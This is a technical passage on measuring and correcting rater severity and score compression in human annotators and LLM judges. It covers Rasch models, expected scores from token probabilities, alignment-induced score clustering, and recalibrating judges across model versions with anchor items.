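Even with plenty of overlap and well-estimated severities, the model can't recover differences between outputs that everyone scored at the maximum. Under the Rasch equation, the chance of a top score rises with quality but never reaches 100%. So if every rater gives an output the maximum on every criterion, a higher estimate of its quality always fits the scores slightly better, and the best-fitting value is infinite.

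According to Winsteps' *Xtreme (extreme score adjustment)*, Linacre's program avoids printing an infinite quality for a perfect total by assuming the total is slightly less than perfect, by default 0.3 of a score point. In *Unmeasurable*, Linacre discusses a person who received a 5 from every rater. The data show that 5 is better than 4 but not by how much, so the analyst has to decide. One option is to invent a 4 for each 5 and weight them equally, which places the person at about 4.5.

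Two outputs with perfect scores from the same raters get the same estimate, however different the outputs are. Their estimates can differ if the scores came from different raters, because a 7 from a severe rater is stronger evidence of quality than a 7 from a lenient one. With the same thresholds and criteria, the gap between the estimates equals the difference in the raters' severity, so it contains no information about how far either output exceeds the standard for a 7.

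Ceilings also weaken the overlap that the adjustment depends on. Suppose answer B in the example had been good enough to get a 10 from both raters. The lenient rater could not have scored it higher than the severe one, so B would no longer show the 3-point gap between them. The Facets manual therefore requires the links between raters to come from scores that are not at the extremes. As models improve, more shared outputs picked at random will get the maximum score, and fewer will be useful for comparing annotators. A developer could avoid this by deliberately including some shared outputs of middling quality.

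### When severity changes during the work

The basic model gives each rater one fixed severity. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, gives each rater a separate severity for every session, which might be an hour or a day, and links each session to the one before:

$$\beta_{rt} \sim N(\beta_{r,t-1},\ \sigma_r)$$

Here $\beta_{rt}$ is the severity of rater $r$ in session $t$. It follows a normal distribution centred on the rater's severity in the previous session, with a standard deviation of $\sigma_r$. The larger $\sigma_r$ is, the more the rater drifts between sessions. Because raters tend to change gradually, linking the sessions gives more accurate estimates than treating them as unrelated.

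Uto designed the model for exams, and it assumes that the quality of the work follows the same distribution in every session. That is reasonable when markers receive essays in random order, but it would be a poor assumption for preference data collected while the model being rated improves, because the fit could attribute some of the improvement to growing leniency. Here too, the safeguard is to include old outputs in new sessions.

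A rater's severity may also depend partly on the quality of the item they have just rated. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) models the expected shift in severity as $a_r\theta_{\text{prev}}$, where $\theta_{\text{prev}}$ is the quality of the previous item and $a_r$ is a coefficient for the rater. After a good item, a rater with a positive $a_r$ becomes harsher, as an annotator might when a dense explanation follows a very clear one, while a rater with a negative $a_r$ becomes more lenient.

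The model also lets discrimination, meaning how strongly scores respond to real differences in quality, change smoothly over a sequence of ratings. Park's simulations of essay scoring suggested that such changes can do more damage than changes in severity.

Mignemi and colleagues tried the model on ratings of smells rather than language model outputs. Each of 100 people smelled ten substances and rated how pleasant, warm, familiar and edible they seemed. Discrimination rose from about 0.86 for the first smell to a peak of about 1.10 around the eighth or ninth, then dipped slightly, which suggests that people needed a few ratings to warm up. The evidence that one smell affected the rating of the next was weaker. Some people had large estimated effects, but their uncertainty intervals included zero.

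Accounting for order improved the model's predictive score by only 14 points, whereas allowing for individual reactions to particular smells, and for quirks of certain smells on certain scales, had improved it by about 1,500. Ten ratings are also too few to show how an annotator's ratings change after several hours. The result still gives annotation projects a reason to randomise the order of outputs and to begin with a few practice items.

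### Annotators who contradict themselves

All of these models assume that a rater has some standard, even if it changes. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question whether annotators always have one. They used PRISM, a public dataset of human ratings of language model answers on a 100-point scale, and searched for cases where a person had scored the same model's identical answer to the same prompt more than once.

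They found 44 cases in which the two scores differed by at least 15 points, with an average gap of 35 points and a maximum of 90. One annotator scored a model's polite reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 89 and 15 to a correct explanation of whether one may bury a geocache, a container hidden for other people to find.

The researchers sorted the 44 contradictions by possible cause. In 25, they saw no plausible basis for a preference, as with the greeting. Another 14 involved answers that people could reasonably view in two ways. For example, a neutral reply about whether a celebrity is a good role model might seem balanced one day and evasive the next. Four looked like carelessness, including a score of 47 for an answer that only repeated the question. The last involved a political statement on which the annotator seemed to have real but unsettled views.

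The sample is small, and Ghafouri and colleagues selected it for being inconsistent, so it can't show how often annotators contradict themselves. A broader count doesn't show this either, because it matched prompts but not answers. In that count, 136 of 683 pairs of ratings for near-identical prompts (20%) differed by at least 15 points. When the researchers required the answers to match as well, only 65 of the 136 pairs remained. In the other 71, the annotator had scored two different answers, which may have deserved different scores.

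Severity adjustment can't correct the scores of an annotator who gives the same reply a 10 and a 100, because no single shift would fix both. Inconsistent annotators can also look lenient or severe. In PluriHarms, a dataset of 0-to-100 ratings of how harmful prompts are, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average than the other half.

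Part of that gap could arise because the scale stops at 100. Someone who believes a prompt deserves a 95 can err upwards by at most 5 points but downwards by as much as 95, so careless ratings of very harmful prompts pull the average down. On a quality scale where most outputs deserve scores near the top, the same limit would make a careless annotator look severe. A model with only a severity term would raise that annotator's scores, but it would be better to give those scores less weight.

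## Why model judges repeat a few scores, and how to get finer ones

When a model judge gives an answer a 4, developers can often see how close it came to giving a 3 or a 5, which they can't see with a human annotator. A language model writes in tokens, short pieces of text such as a word or a digit, and before writing each one it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Where the score belongs, some of that probability falls on 3, some on 4 and some on 5. The judge usually writes the most likely number, and the software that collects the scores records only that number.

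Suppose a judge scores two explanations of heat pumps from 1 to 5, with these probabilities:

| Explanation | 3 | 4 | 5 | Reported score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 40% | 55% | 5% | 4 | 3.65 |
| Clear | 5% | 55% | 40% | 4 | 4.35 |

Both explanations get a 4, although the judge's second most likely score is 3 for the dense one and 5 for the clear one. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, prove that different distributions can produce the same score on any scale. They construct two distributions that each put more than half of the probability on the same score and the rest on one other score. The judge gives that score in both cases, even though it is more probable in one than in the other.

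The last column of the table gives the expected score, which is the average of all the possible scores weighted by their probabilities:

$$E = \sum_s s\,p(s)$$

For the dense explanation, the expected score is 3 × 0.40 + 4 × 0.55 + 5 × 0.05, or 3.65. *TrustJudge* includes a real case in which a judge rating a travel post about Hawaii put 62% of the probability on 3 and 38% on 4. The reported score was 3, but the expected score was 3.38.

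Expected scores separate the two heat-pump explanations only because the judge put substantial probability on its second choices. If it had put 99% on 4 both times, and the last 1% on 3 for one explanation and 5 for the other, the expected scores would be 3.99 and 4.01. A slight change to the prompt could reverse a gap that small. Expected scores add little information when a judge puts nearly all its probability on the same number for most outputs, and there is some evidence that training makes judges more likely to do this.

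### Alignment training and the pile at 8

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then train it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer, a stage called alignment. Almost all judges are aligned models. *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models* (Sato, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether alignment makes judges overuse certain numbers. It compared four small models (Gemma, Mistral, Llama 3 and Qwen 2, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters) before and after alignment.

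Each version used a 0-to-9 scale to rate translations in seven language pairs and grammar corrections in one English and two Japanese datasets. It scored every item ten times, and the researchers averaged the results. Before alignment, the distribution of scores differed between models and languages. After alignment, the scores clustered around 8 in much the same shape for most languages, even where human scores were distributed quite differently.

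To measure the clustering, Sato and colleagues used kurtosis, which can be written as

$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{x_i-\bar{x}}{s}\right)^4 - 3$$

where $x_i$ is the score of output $i$, $\bar{x}$ is the mean and $s$ is the standard deviation. A normal, bell-shaped distribution has a kurtosis of 0. Because of the fourth power, kurtosis is very high when nearly all scores sit together and a few lie far away. If 99 outputs get an 8 and one gets a 3, it is about 95. If half the outputs get a 7 and half get an 8, it is −2, the lowest possible value, although the judge has used only two numbers. Kurtosis can therefore detect one dominant pile, but it can miss other forms of scale compression.

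The most extreme case was Gemma rating English-to-German translations. Alignment raised its kurtosis from 0.27 to 128, and its correlation with human scores fell from 0.33 to 0.08.

Usually, though, aligned models correlated better with human scores. In translation they did so in 24 of the 28 combinations of model and language pair, and all four exceptions were Gemma. In grammar they did so in 8 of the 12 cases. The unaligned models' scores probably varied partly because the models understood the instructions poorly, which makes scores somewhat random. Kurtosis rose in all 12 grammar cases but in only 15 of the 28 translation cases, so the effect on translation was less uniform than the Gemma figures suggest.

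Scores clustered most strongly for widely used languages such as German and Chinese, and only weakly for Nepali and Sinhala. Sato and colleagues suggest that this is because alignment data contain less Nepali and Sinhala. Another possible reason is that the English-German translations were similar in quality, since the human scores for that pair also had the highest kurtosis of the seven language pairs.

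Across models and datasets, higher kurtosis went with lower correlation with human scores (the correlation between the two measures was −0.60). The researchers propose using kurtosis to choose a judge when no human scores are available. This might work for choosing between aligned models, but it would work poorly for choosing between an aligned model and an unaligned one, because the unaligned versions often had low kurtosis and still did worse.

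Three of the four models were also more likely to give fluent translations the dataset's most common score, although the correlations were weak. If that holds for other kinds of text, repeated scores will become more common as models write better.

The study can't show which part of alignment causes the clustering, because the models' developers haven't fully disclosed their methods and data. The models are also small and date from 2023 and 2024.

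### Temperature, reweighting and a different range

Sato and colleagues tried three remedies on the aligned models. The first was to raise the temperature, which makes a model's choice of tokens more random. The scores then clustered less on a few values, especially the most common one, but they did not become more accurate. Their correlation with human scores was highest at temperatures close to the models' normal settings, 1.0 for Gemma and 0.7 for the others.

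The second remedy reweights the ten scores for each output. A score counts for more if humans use it more often than the judge does, and for less if the judge overuses it:

$$\hat{y} = \frac{\sum_i w_i y_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{q(y_i)}{p(y_i)}$$

Here $y_i$ is one of the ten scores, $q$ is how often humans give that score, and $p$ is how often the judge gives it. Suppose the judge gives an 8 to 60% of outputs and humans give it to 20%. An 8 then has a weight of 1/3. If the judge gives a 6 to 5% of outputs and humans give it to 15%, a 6 has a weight of 3. An output with nine 8s and one 6 drops from an average of 7.8 to 7.0, because the 6 counts as much as the nine 8s combined. An output with ten 8s still gets an 8. The extra weight on the 6 helps if that score reflects a real flaw, but adds noise if it was a fluke.

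The third remedy simply asks for scores in a different range. The table shows correlations with human scores for the English grammar corrections.

| Aligned model | 0–9 | 0–9, reweighted | 1–5 | 1–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Mistral | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Qwen 2 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

The 1–5 range gave three of the four models their best result or tied for it. Reweighting helped Mistral but removed almost all of Llama's correlation, even though it lowered Llama's kurtosis from 3.5 to 1.0. On the English-German translations, the 1–100 range raised Gemma's correlation from 0.08 to 0.14, while Llama and Qwen did best with 0–9. Sato and colleagues consider changing the range the most promising of the three remedies, but they found no range that suited every model and task, so a developer would have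 to test several ranges against human scores.

### Piles below the top of the scale

Judges can also avoid the maximum score. Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, studied the Clock Drawing Test, in which patients draw a clock showing ten past eleven. Low scores may indicate cognitive impairment. They gave several models 597 drawings and a written rubric from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). They chose about 100 drawings for each reference score, so a judge that matched the reference scores would have used all six about equally often.

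GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings whose reference score was 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 whose reference score was 5. This pull toward the middle of the scale, called central tendency, is also seen in human raters. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet showed it more strongly. The problem didn't show in a common measure of agreement, which counts any score within one point of the reference as agreeing. By that measure, GPT-5 agreed with the reference on 92% of drawings, about the same as an image model trained on them.

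GPT-5 gave a 5 to 22 drawings that deserved a 5 and to 26 that deserved a 4. This suggests that it could hardly tell a 4 from a 5, or that it drew the line between them in a different place from the human scorers. Raising all its scores would not fix either problem. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model could assign extreme scores but tended not to. But a judge that recognised the best drawings and only held back from the top score should still have given more 5s to drawings that deserved a 5 than to drawings that deserved a 4.

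Zhang and colleagues tested two explanations. The first was that the model lacked a clear standard for each score. Showing GPT-5 30 scored drawings as examples raised the share of top drawings it scored correctly from 22% to 52%, but at the bottom of the scale the share rose only from 35% to 41%. The second was that medical language made the model cautious, but when they removed that language, the share of top drawings scored correctly fell to 5%. The researchers suspect that the model picks up people's reluctance to give extreme ratings through alignment, though they did not test this.

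### Debiasing with random numbers

If a judge overuses a number out of habit, the habit should also appear when there is nothing to judge. Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, ask the judge for a random number on the scoring scale and record the probability of each choice. An unbiased model would make all the numbers equally likely. The method then corrects the judge's real scores:

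$$\tilde{p}(y) \propto p(y)\left(\frac{u}{p_{\text{random}}(y)}\right)^{\lambda}$$

Here $p(y)$ is the judge's original probability for score $y$, $u$ is the equal share each number should have, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. On a five-number scale, $u$ is 20%. If the model picks 4 as its random number 40% of the time, a full correction with $\lambda = 1$ halves the weight of a 4. If it picks 3 5% of the time, the correction quadruples the weight of a 3.

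When asked for a random number, Llama and Prometheus favoured the highest, Gemma favoured both ends of the range, and Qwen and Mistral often produced a 1. These preferences also changed with the scoring range and when the researchers put the evaluation instructions before the request. A correction measured for one task may therefore be wrong for another.

With the task instructions included, debiasing raised the five judges' average rank correlation with human scores from 0.34 to 0.38 for summaries and from 0.62 to 0.72 for the similarity of two sentences. Most of the gain on sentence similarity came from Llama, which rose from 0.07 to 0.47, while none of the other four judges gained more than 0.06.

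The method failed on HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores, which run from 0 to 4. The average rank correlation rose only from 0.130 to 0.138, and another measure of correlation fell slightly. Humans gave 4 more often than any other score, but four of the five judges gave most outputs a 3. Since the models seldom chose 3 as a random number, the correction made a 3 even more likely.

Asato and colleagues attribute the cluster of 3s to the models' limited ability, but the wording of the scale may also have contributed. A 4 required a perfect and comprehensive answer, while a 3 was for good answers that could be slightly more comprehensive, which is true of nearly any answer. Either way, the cluster seems to have come from how the judges assessed the answers, so a test that gave them no answers to assess could not detect it. Another way to check whether judges favour a number itself or the judgement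 it represents is to reverse the scale, so that low numbers mean good work.

### How much expected scores help

An expected score is the mean of the probability distribution that the judge has already produced over the possible scores. Unlike the corrections above, it doesn't change the judge's probabilities or the numbers it can choose from. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared expected scores with the most likely score (the mode). They used four judges and two sets of answer pairs in which people had already identified the better answer. A judge earned one point for picking that answer and half a point for a tie. Across several ways of prompting the judges, the expected score was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons.

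When GPT-4o scored answers one at a time from 1 to 9, without writing out its reasoning first, using expected scores raised its accuracy on the larger set from 84.0% to 88.0%. It raised a small Llama model's accuracy from 72.2% to 79.3%.

Nearly all of this gain came from ties. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of the pairs, and on those pairs the expected score picked the right answer 72% of the time. A tie already earns half a point, so breaking these ties should add 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or about 3.7 of the 4 points. For Llama, which tied on 35% of pairs, the same calculation gives 6.7 of its 7.1 points. On pairs without ties, the expected score was about as accurate as the most likely score. Using the expected score is therefore most useful for judges that give many outputs the same score.

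Expected scores help less when the judge writes out its reasoning first. Developers often ask a judge to explain its view before scoring, and once the explanation favors one side, the score tends to follow. On a scale rescaled to 0–1, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's score probabilities was 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it. Removing the reasoning raised the accuracy of expected scores by an average of 6.5 points across the four judges, compared with 1.4 points for the most likely score. Most of the 6.5-point gain came from the three smaller models, while GPT-4o gained only 0.6 points. Wang, Zhang and Choi also tried only one way of asking for reasoning in each setting, and current judges are much stronger, so their result is weak evidence against using reasoning now.

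*TrustJudge* tests whether expected scores reduce conflicts in which a judge scores answer A above answer B but prefers B when it sees the two side by side. The judge scores each answer from 1 to 100, and the researchers convert the expected score to the original five-point scale. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge, this cut the share of pairs with such conflicts from 23.3% to 14.9%. Expected scores alone cut it to 17.1%, and the finer scale alone to 17.9%.

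Part of the reduction comes from how conflicts are defined, since they include pairs with equal scores but a clear winner in the direct comparison. Even breaking those ties at random would resolve about half of them. The effect on accuracy was smaller. On the five-point scale, the expected score was closer than the plain score to a human-checked reference in 52% of cases for the large Llama judge, 50% for GPT-4o, and only 45% for the smallest judge. Some conflicts also became more common, rising from 21% to 30% with a small Qwen judge on writing tasks.

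The finer scores seemed to help training. Wang, Song and colleagues trained two small models with Direct Preference Optimization, using a judge's scores to select pairs of better and worse answers. Replacing plain five-point scores with expected scores on the 100-point scale raised one model's win rate on a standard test from 20.9% to 24.2%, and the other's from 15.1% to 18.8%. After adjusting for answer length, the gains were 1.4 and 1.7 percentage points, so longer answers may explain part of the improvement.

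### Twenty levels and repeated scoring

A judge given more score levels won't necessarily use them. When Wang, Zhang and Choi replaced the 1–9 scale with 1–99, the share of ties between GPT-4o's most likely scores rose from 17% to 20%, though Llama's fell from 35% to 24%. The accuracy of expected scores fell by 1.3 points for GPT-4o and stayed the same for Llama.

Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, use 20 levels, which is also the number of token probabilities that their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, makes available at each position. The levels are letters, which makes it easier to read the probability of each level than it would be with two-digit numbers. They average the expected score over several criteria and several attempts:

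$$R = \frac{1}{CK}\sum_{c,\,k} E_{ck}$$

$E_{ck}$ is the expected score for criterion $c$ on attempt $k$, $C$ is the number of criteria, and $K$ is the number of times the judge scores each criterion.

An example from Kwok and colleagues shows what the method adds. Two AI agents had to speed up a slow database query without changing its results. The successful agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish, then compared the two outputs. The other agent interrupted the original query, ran it on an altered copy of the database, and never made a valid comparison. The judge identified this flaw in its written reasoning but described it in mild terms. The researchers had the judge score the pair 100 times.

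| Method | Right agent higher | Tie | Wrong agent higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest score, 1 to 5 | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Expected score, 1 to 5 | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Expected score, 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 |

The plain judge usually gave both agents the same score, often the maximum of 5. Expected scores removed every tie but put the wrong agent ahead 31 times, which the plain judge never did. If a tie counts as half right, the plain judge gets 56 points out of 100, against 69 and 77 for the other two methods. A developer who used one of those methods to train a model on a single run would replace many ties with mostly correct rankings and some wrong ones. Averaging several runs should help, since the right agent came out ahead more often than the wrong one.

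The pattern was similar on a larger sample of command-line tasks. The plain judge tied on 26.7% of pairs when it scored them once and on 5.5% when the researchers averaged 16 attempts. Expected scores never tied. Their accuracy was 74.7% after one attempt, about as good as the plain judge after 16, and rose to 77.5% with 16 attempts. Repetition averages out random variation but not errors that the judge makes every time. Dividing the judgement into three criteria also helped. Each criterion was 75.2% to 76.4% accurate on its own, and the three together were 78.3% accurate.

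### What a finer reading cannot recover

Expected scores require token probabilities, which some models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, do not return. Kwok and colleagues work around this by having GPT-5.5 write an assessment, then giving that assessment and the two outputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose probabilities they can read. This method was 80.1% accurate on the command-line tasks, compared with 74.9% for GPT-5.5's own whole-number scores. Because Gemini produces the final score, any leniency or tendency to repeat certain numbers in its scoring will affect the result.

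A developer can also estimate the expected score by sampling the judge's score many times and taking the average. If the scores for an output have a standard deviation of 0.5, the average of ten has a typical error of about 0.16, which is enough to hide small differences between good outputs. Averaging ten scores also takes ten times as many model calls as asking once.

An expected score reflects both the quality of an answer and the judge's uncertainty. A judge that puts all its probability on 8 gives an expected score of 8, and so does a judge that splits its probability equally between 6 and 10. At the top of a scale, uncertainty can only lower the expected score, so an excellent but unusual answer might score below a routine one just because the judge is less certain about it.

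The most serious limit of expected scores and extra levels is that neither gives the judge new information about an output, as Kwok and colleagues acknowledge. If the judge overlooks an error in one of two answers, it may assign both the same score probabilities, and their expected scores will then be equal however many levels the scale has. The aligned Gemma's scores for German translations were averages of ten samples, which roughly approximate expected scores, yet they clustered tightly and had almost no relation to the human scores.

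## Severity differences between judges and between model versions

One judge's scores may not be comparable with another's, however finely a developer reads them. Two judges can put the three heat-pump answers in the same order while one of them scores every answer two points lower. Sunkavalli measured such differences on student essays, which come with human scores for comparison, and pre-registered the audit, fixing the hypotheses and the rules for testing them before collecting any scores.

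Twelve model judges from four providers scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for the ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam. Eleven of them also scored 1,400 English essays from the public ASAP dataset; the twelfth, Claude Sonnet 4, became unavailable partway through the study. Each judge scored each of its essays three times.

### Most judges were harsher than people

The ENEM has five criteria worth up to 200 points each, so totals run from 0 to 1000. Of the 12 model judges, 11 were harsher than the human reference, although people commonly think of model judges as generous. The judges' average differences from the human scores ranged from 30 points above (Llama 3.3) to 189 points below (Claude Sonnet 4.6).

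That reference is fairly weak, because the scores came from websites that correct practice essays and the dataset doesn't identify who gave them. If those correctors were generous, accurate judges would look harsh. The English essays offer a better test, because two trained raters scored each one. All 11 judges were harsher than the average of the two raters on all four sets. Averaged over the sets, the gap ranged from 12% to 31% of the scale, depending on the judge, while the two raters differed from each other by about 1%.

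Severity also depended on the prompt. When Sunkavalli reworded the English instructions, the judges' order from most lenient to most severe changed considerably (the rank correlation between the two orders was 0.56), though the Portuguese order changed less (0.89). Asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones shifted some judges by more than half a standard deviation on the same essays. The judges also had to answer briefly, without reasoning first. A severity estimate therefore applies to a judge with a particular prompt and scale, and may not hold for others. A harsh average also doesn't show that a judge catches mistakes, since the judge can mark down good work and still pass wrong answers.

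### Why correlation cannot detect severity

Although the judges' averages differed by up to 219 points, their correlations with the human scores all fell between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation compares each score with the average of the rater who gave it. If a judge adds $b$ points to every score $s$, its average also rises by $b$, so the distances from the average stay the same. With $h$ for the human score,

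$$r(h,\,s+b) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(h,\,s+b)}{\sigma_h\,\sigma_{s+b}} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(h,\,s)}{\sigma_h\,\sigma_s} = r(h,\,s)$$

If answers have quality 5, 7 and 9, a judge that scores them 3, 5 and 7 has a correlation of 1 with quality, even though each score is two points too low. A judge that scores them 7.25, 7.75 and 8.25 also has a correlation of 1, so correlation can miss scale compression as well as a constant difference in severity.

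The root-mean-square error, a typical size of miss in which large misses count for more, does include severity. It splits into two parts:

$$\text{RMSE}^2 = (\text{average gap})^2 + (\text{standard deviation of the gaps})^2$$

Sonnet 4.6 had the largest error of the 12 judges, at 243 points. Its average gap from the human scores was 189, and accounting for that severity leaves an error of about 153, the smallest of any judge. Llama 3.3, the only lenient judge, had an error of 183 and an average gap of 30, which leaves about 180, the largest remaining error.

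Differences in severity between judges accounted for 16.7% of the variance in essay scores, and variation between repeated scores by the same judge accounted for 7.8%. Averaging several scores from the same judge reduces only the second source of variance.

Sunkavalli also tested whether severity distorts the choice of a judge, first ranking the judges by weighted kappa, which partly reflects severity, then correcting each judge's severity using half the essays and ranking the judges again on the other half. Sixteen pairs of judges swapped places, but the largest swap involved a kappa difference of only 0.029. Random corrections could produce swaps of up to 0.107, so the result did not support the hypothesis. Severity could still affect the choice among the top five judges, because they were only about 0.03 apart and the test could not have detected a reversal that small.

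### Harsher on better essays, on some exams

A single severity figure is adequate only if a judge is equally harsh on good and bad work. On the Brazilian essays, the judges averaged 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth and 216 points below it for the strongest fifth. Scale compression would produce this pattern, but so would errors in the human scores. Suppose an essay deserves 700 and a generous human corrector gives it 900. The inflated score puts the essay in the strongest fifth, and a judge that correctly gives it 700 appears to be 200 points too harsh.

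Sunkavalli avoided this problem on the English essays, which had two raters, by grouping them by the first rater's score and comparing the judges with the second rater, whose errors don't affect the grouping. On two of the four sets, all 11 judges were still harsher on better essays. The third set showed no such pattern, and on the fourth, which consisted of long stories, most judges were harsher on the weaker ones. Some of the compression is therefore real, but a developer has to check for it on each task.

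### Five changes of version

The panel included five pairs of older and newer models from the same provider. The table compares them on the Brazilian essays. A negative gap means that the judge was harsher than the human reference.

| Change | Average gap to human score | Shift | Correlation | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | −101 to −56 | +45 | 0.51 to 0.51 | 0.32 to 0.36 |
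| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −56 to −189 | −133 | 0.51 to 0.53 | 0.36 to 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −127 to −147 | −19 | 0.55 to 0.56 | 0.36 to 0.35 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | −148 to −23 | +125 | 0.47 to 0.50 | 0.18 to 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | +30 to −40 | −71 | 0.50 to 0.53 | 0.38 to 0.38 |

All five shifts were larger than chance would explain. Two were toward leniency and three toward harshness, and Claude Sonnet shifted in opposite directions at successive updates. Because Sunkavalli used models hosted on Amazon's servers, a change in how the provider runs a model could account for part of a shift.

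Sunkavalli had predicted that this drift would be silent, changing severity but not weighted kappa, but kappa clearly moved in four of the five cases. It rose when the judge's average moved towards the human one and fell when it moved away. Llama went from 30 points above the reference to 40 below, about as far off as before, and its kappa hardly changed. Correlation barely moved in any of the five cases, so a developer who monitored only correlation would have missed even the 133-point shift.

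### Recalibration with anchor items

To correct a judge's severity, a developer collects anchor items (outputs with trusted human scores) and has the judge score them too. The developer then fits a rule that converts the judge's scores into human ones and applies it to the judge's scores on new outputs.

The simplest rule is an offset, which adds the average difference between the human scores and the judge's scores:

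$$\hat{s} = s + (\bar{h} - \bar{s})$$

A linear mapping also stretches or shrinks the distances between scores. The line with the smallest squared error is

$$\hat{s} = \bar{h} + r\,\frac{\sigma_h}{\sigma_s}\,(s - \bar{s})$$

An equipercentile mapping matches ranks instead. If the judge's 6 is higher than 84% of its scores for the anchors, the mapping converts the 6 to the human score that is higher than 84% of the human scores.

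Suppose people gave the anchors an average of 6 with a standard deviation of 3, the judge gave them an average of 4 with a standard deviation of 2, and the correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.5. The judge gives a new answer a 6. The offset turns this into 8 and the linear mapping into 7.5. If both sets of scores have the same bell shape, the equipercentile mapping turns it into 9.

Sunkavalli tested all three with 100 anchors, measuring the error on 400 other essays and averaging over the judges and 200 random splits.

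| Method | Error on the 0–1000 scale |
|---|---|
| No calibration | 191 |
| Offset | 160 |
| Linear | 154 |
| Equipercentile | 178 |

The linear mapping's advantage over the offset is too small to be certain. An offset based on ten essays already cut the error to 167, so most of the benefit came from the first few anchors.

These errors are still large. The human scores had a standard deviation of about 180 points, so giving every essay the average human score would produce an error of about 180. The uncalibrated judges had larger errors than that, and the best calibration had only a modestly smaller one. Some of the remaining error must come from the human scores.

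Sunkavalli attributes the poor result of the equipercentile mapping to overfitting, meaning that it followed accidents in the 100 anchors. There is a simpler explanation. A mapping that gives the judge's scores the same average and spread as the human scores has an expected error of

$$\sigma_h\sqrt{2(1-r)}$$

Rescaling a judge's scores to match the spread of the human scores gives an expected error of 177 points, using a human spread $\sigma_h$ of 180 and the judges' average correlation $r$ of about 0.515. This is almost exactly the error Sunkavalli reports, and it arises without any overfitting. The best straight-line fit reduces the expected error to $\sigma_h\sqrt{1-r^2}$, or 154 points, by pulling scores towards the average, which leaves them with only about half the spread of the human scores. Neither method changes the order of the essays or separates two essays that the judge scored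 the same.

The remaining errors matter most at a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed on the human scores but failed on Nova Lite's. An offset from 100 anchors cut these wrongful fails to 10% but raised wrongful passes from 1% to 16%, so 26% of the essays were still misclassified. The linear mapping did no better. A developer who keeps only outputs above a certain score for training would face the same kind of error.

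### Catching a shift with 20 essays

Anchors can also show that a judge has changed. The developer has the old and new versions score the same $m$ essays and takes the difference for each essay. If the differences have an average of $\bar{d}$ and a standard deviation of $s_d$, the test statistic is

$$t = \frac{\bar{d}}{s_d/\sqrt{m}}$$

When both versions score the same essays, differences in essay quality cancel out, so even a small sample can be enough to detect a shift in severity. With 20 essays and a standard deviation of 50 points in the score differences, the average difference has a typical error of about 11 points. A 45-point shift is about four times that error and easy to detect, but a 19-point shift is less than twice the error and harder to detect.

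In Sunkavalli's simulations, 20 essays were enough to detect each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point shift between the two Opus versions required about 100 essays. Monitoring weighted kappa worked less well. With 20 essays, it detected the 133-point shift 77% of the time, and it doesn't show whether scores rose or fell.

After detecting a shift, the developer can calibrate each version separately. Without this step, unchanged essays would seem to get 133 points worse after the Sonnet 4.6 update. Calibrating both versions on 100 anchors removed that false decline on average, with a typical error of about 7 points in any one case.

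### Updates that no offset can repair

An offset corrects a new version's scores only if that version scores everything higher or lower by about the same amount. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) separates three kinds of change: a shift of the whole scale, a change in the order of outputs, and a loss of ability to tell outputs apart. Zhang and Yang compared older and newer versions of three open-weight judges, whose files they could keep fixed, on 348 machine-learning research proposals. Of these, 48 served as anchors, some of them deliberately flawed or clean.

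Qwen 3.6 was mostly an example of the first kind. It was about a third of a standard deviation more lenient than Qwen 3.5 on both the anchors and the other proposals.

Gemma 4 changed the order. It was 0.30 standard deviations harsher than Gemma 3 on the anchors, but only 0.11 harsher on the other proposals, a difference that might have been chance. That average combined large shifts in opposite directions, with Gemma 4 0.80 standard deviations harsher on the weakest third and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third. It also separated clean anchors from flawed ones almost four times as widely as Gemma 3 did. This wider spread between good and bad work looks like an improvement, and mapping the new scores back to the old scale would undo part of it. Every mapping that Zhang and Yang tried on Gemma predicted the new scores less accurately than the unadjusted old scores did.

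Mistral Small 3.2 stopped distinguishing between most proposals, giving 93% of them the same score, although it still wrote a specific justification for each. Its average score became only 0.45 standard deviations more lenient. Rewording the prompt restored some of the variation, and the problem didn't occur when the same model reviewed code. The set of proposals in the top 30% changed by 59% after the update, but most of that turnover was noise, since scoring twice with the same version produced turnover only 14 percentage points lower.

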